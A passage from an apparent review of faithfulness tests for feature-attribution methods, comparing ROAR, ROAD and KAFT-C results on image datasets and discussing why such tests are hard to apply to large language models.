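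Integrated Gradients combined with smoothing was among the best methods under ROAD on CIFAR-10, and a closely related version was the best under KAFT-C on ImageNet. Under the original ROAR, however, Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad did worse than random deletion on ImageNet, Birdsnap and Food 101. ROAD and KAFT-C both take less compute than ROAR, but they differ from each other in how they fill in deleted pixels and in whether they adapt the network. Their agreement is therefore some evidence that ROAR ranked this combination too low. It is not decisive, because smoothing also changes the shape of the deletions, which could help a method under both tests.

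### Large language models

The original form of ROAR is impractical for large language models because, as Cai and colleagues point out, repeating the whole training process is infeasible for models that start from a pre-trained version. Madsen and colleagues had already compromised in their 2021 experiments with RoBERTa by repeating only the fine-tuning after each deletion. They kept the same pre-trained weights, so the model retained whatever it had learned about language in pre-training.

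RoBERTa is also small by current standards, and the text models in the F-Fidelity experiments were even smaller. The transformers among them had two or four layers. Zheng and colleagues did not run ROAR on text. These results are a weak guide to how attribution methods would perform on the much larger models behind today's chatbots.

Masked fine-tuning doesn't carry over directly to most chatbots either. It builds on models like RoBERTa, which learn in pre-training to fill in masked words. Most chatbots use causal language models, which learn to predict the next word and usually have no mask token. Madsen and colleagues suggest masking random input words while still training the model to predict the next word, or converting a causal model into one that handles masks. They expect this to be harder than it was for RoBERTa and leave it to future work.

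They also mention a solution that needs no training, which is to tell a chatbot in the prompt that some of the text has been redacted. The test would then take very little compute, but the model might not treat the gaps as missing information. Researchers would still need something like the MaSF check to find out whether its answers change because words are missing or because the redacted text looks unusual.
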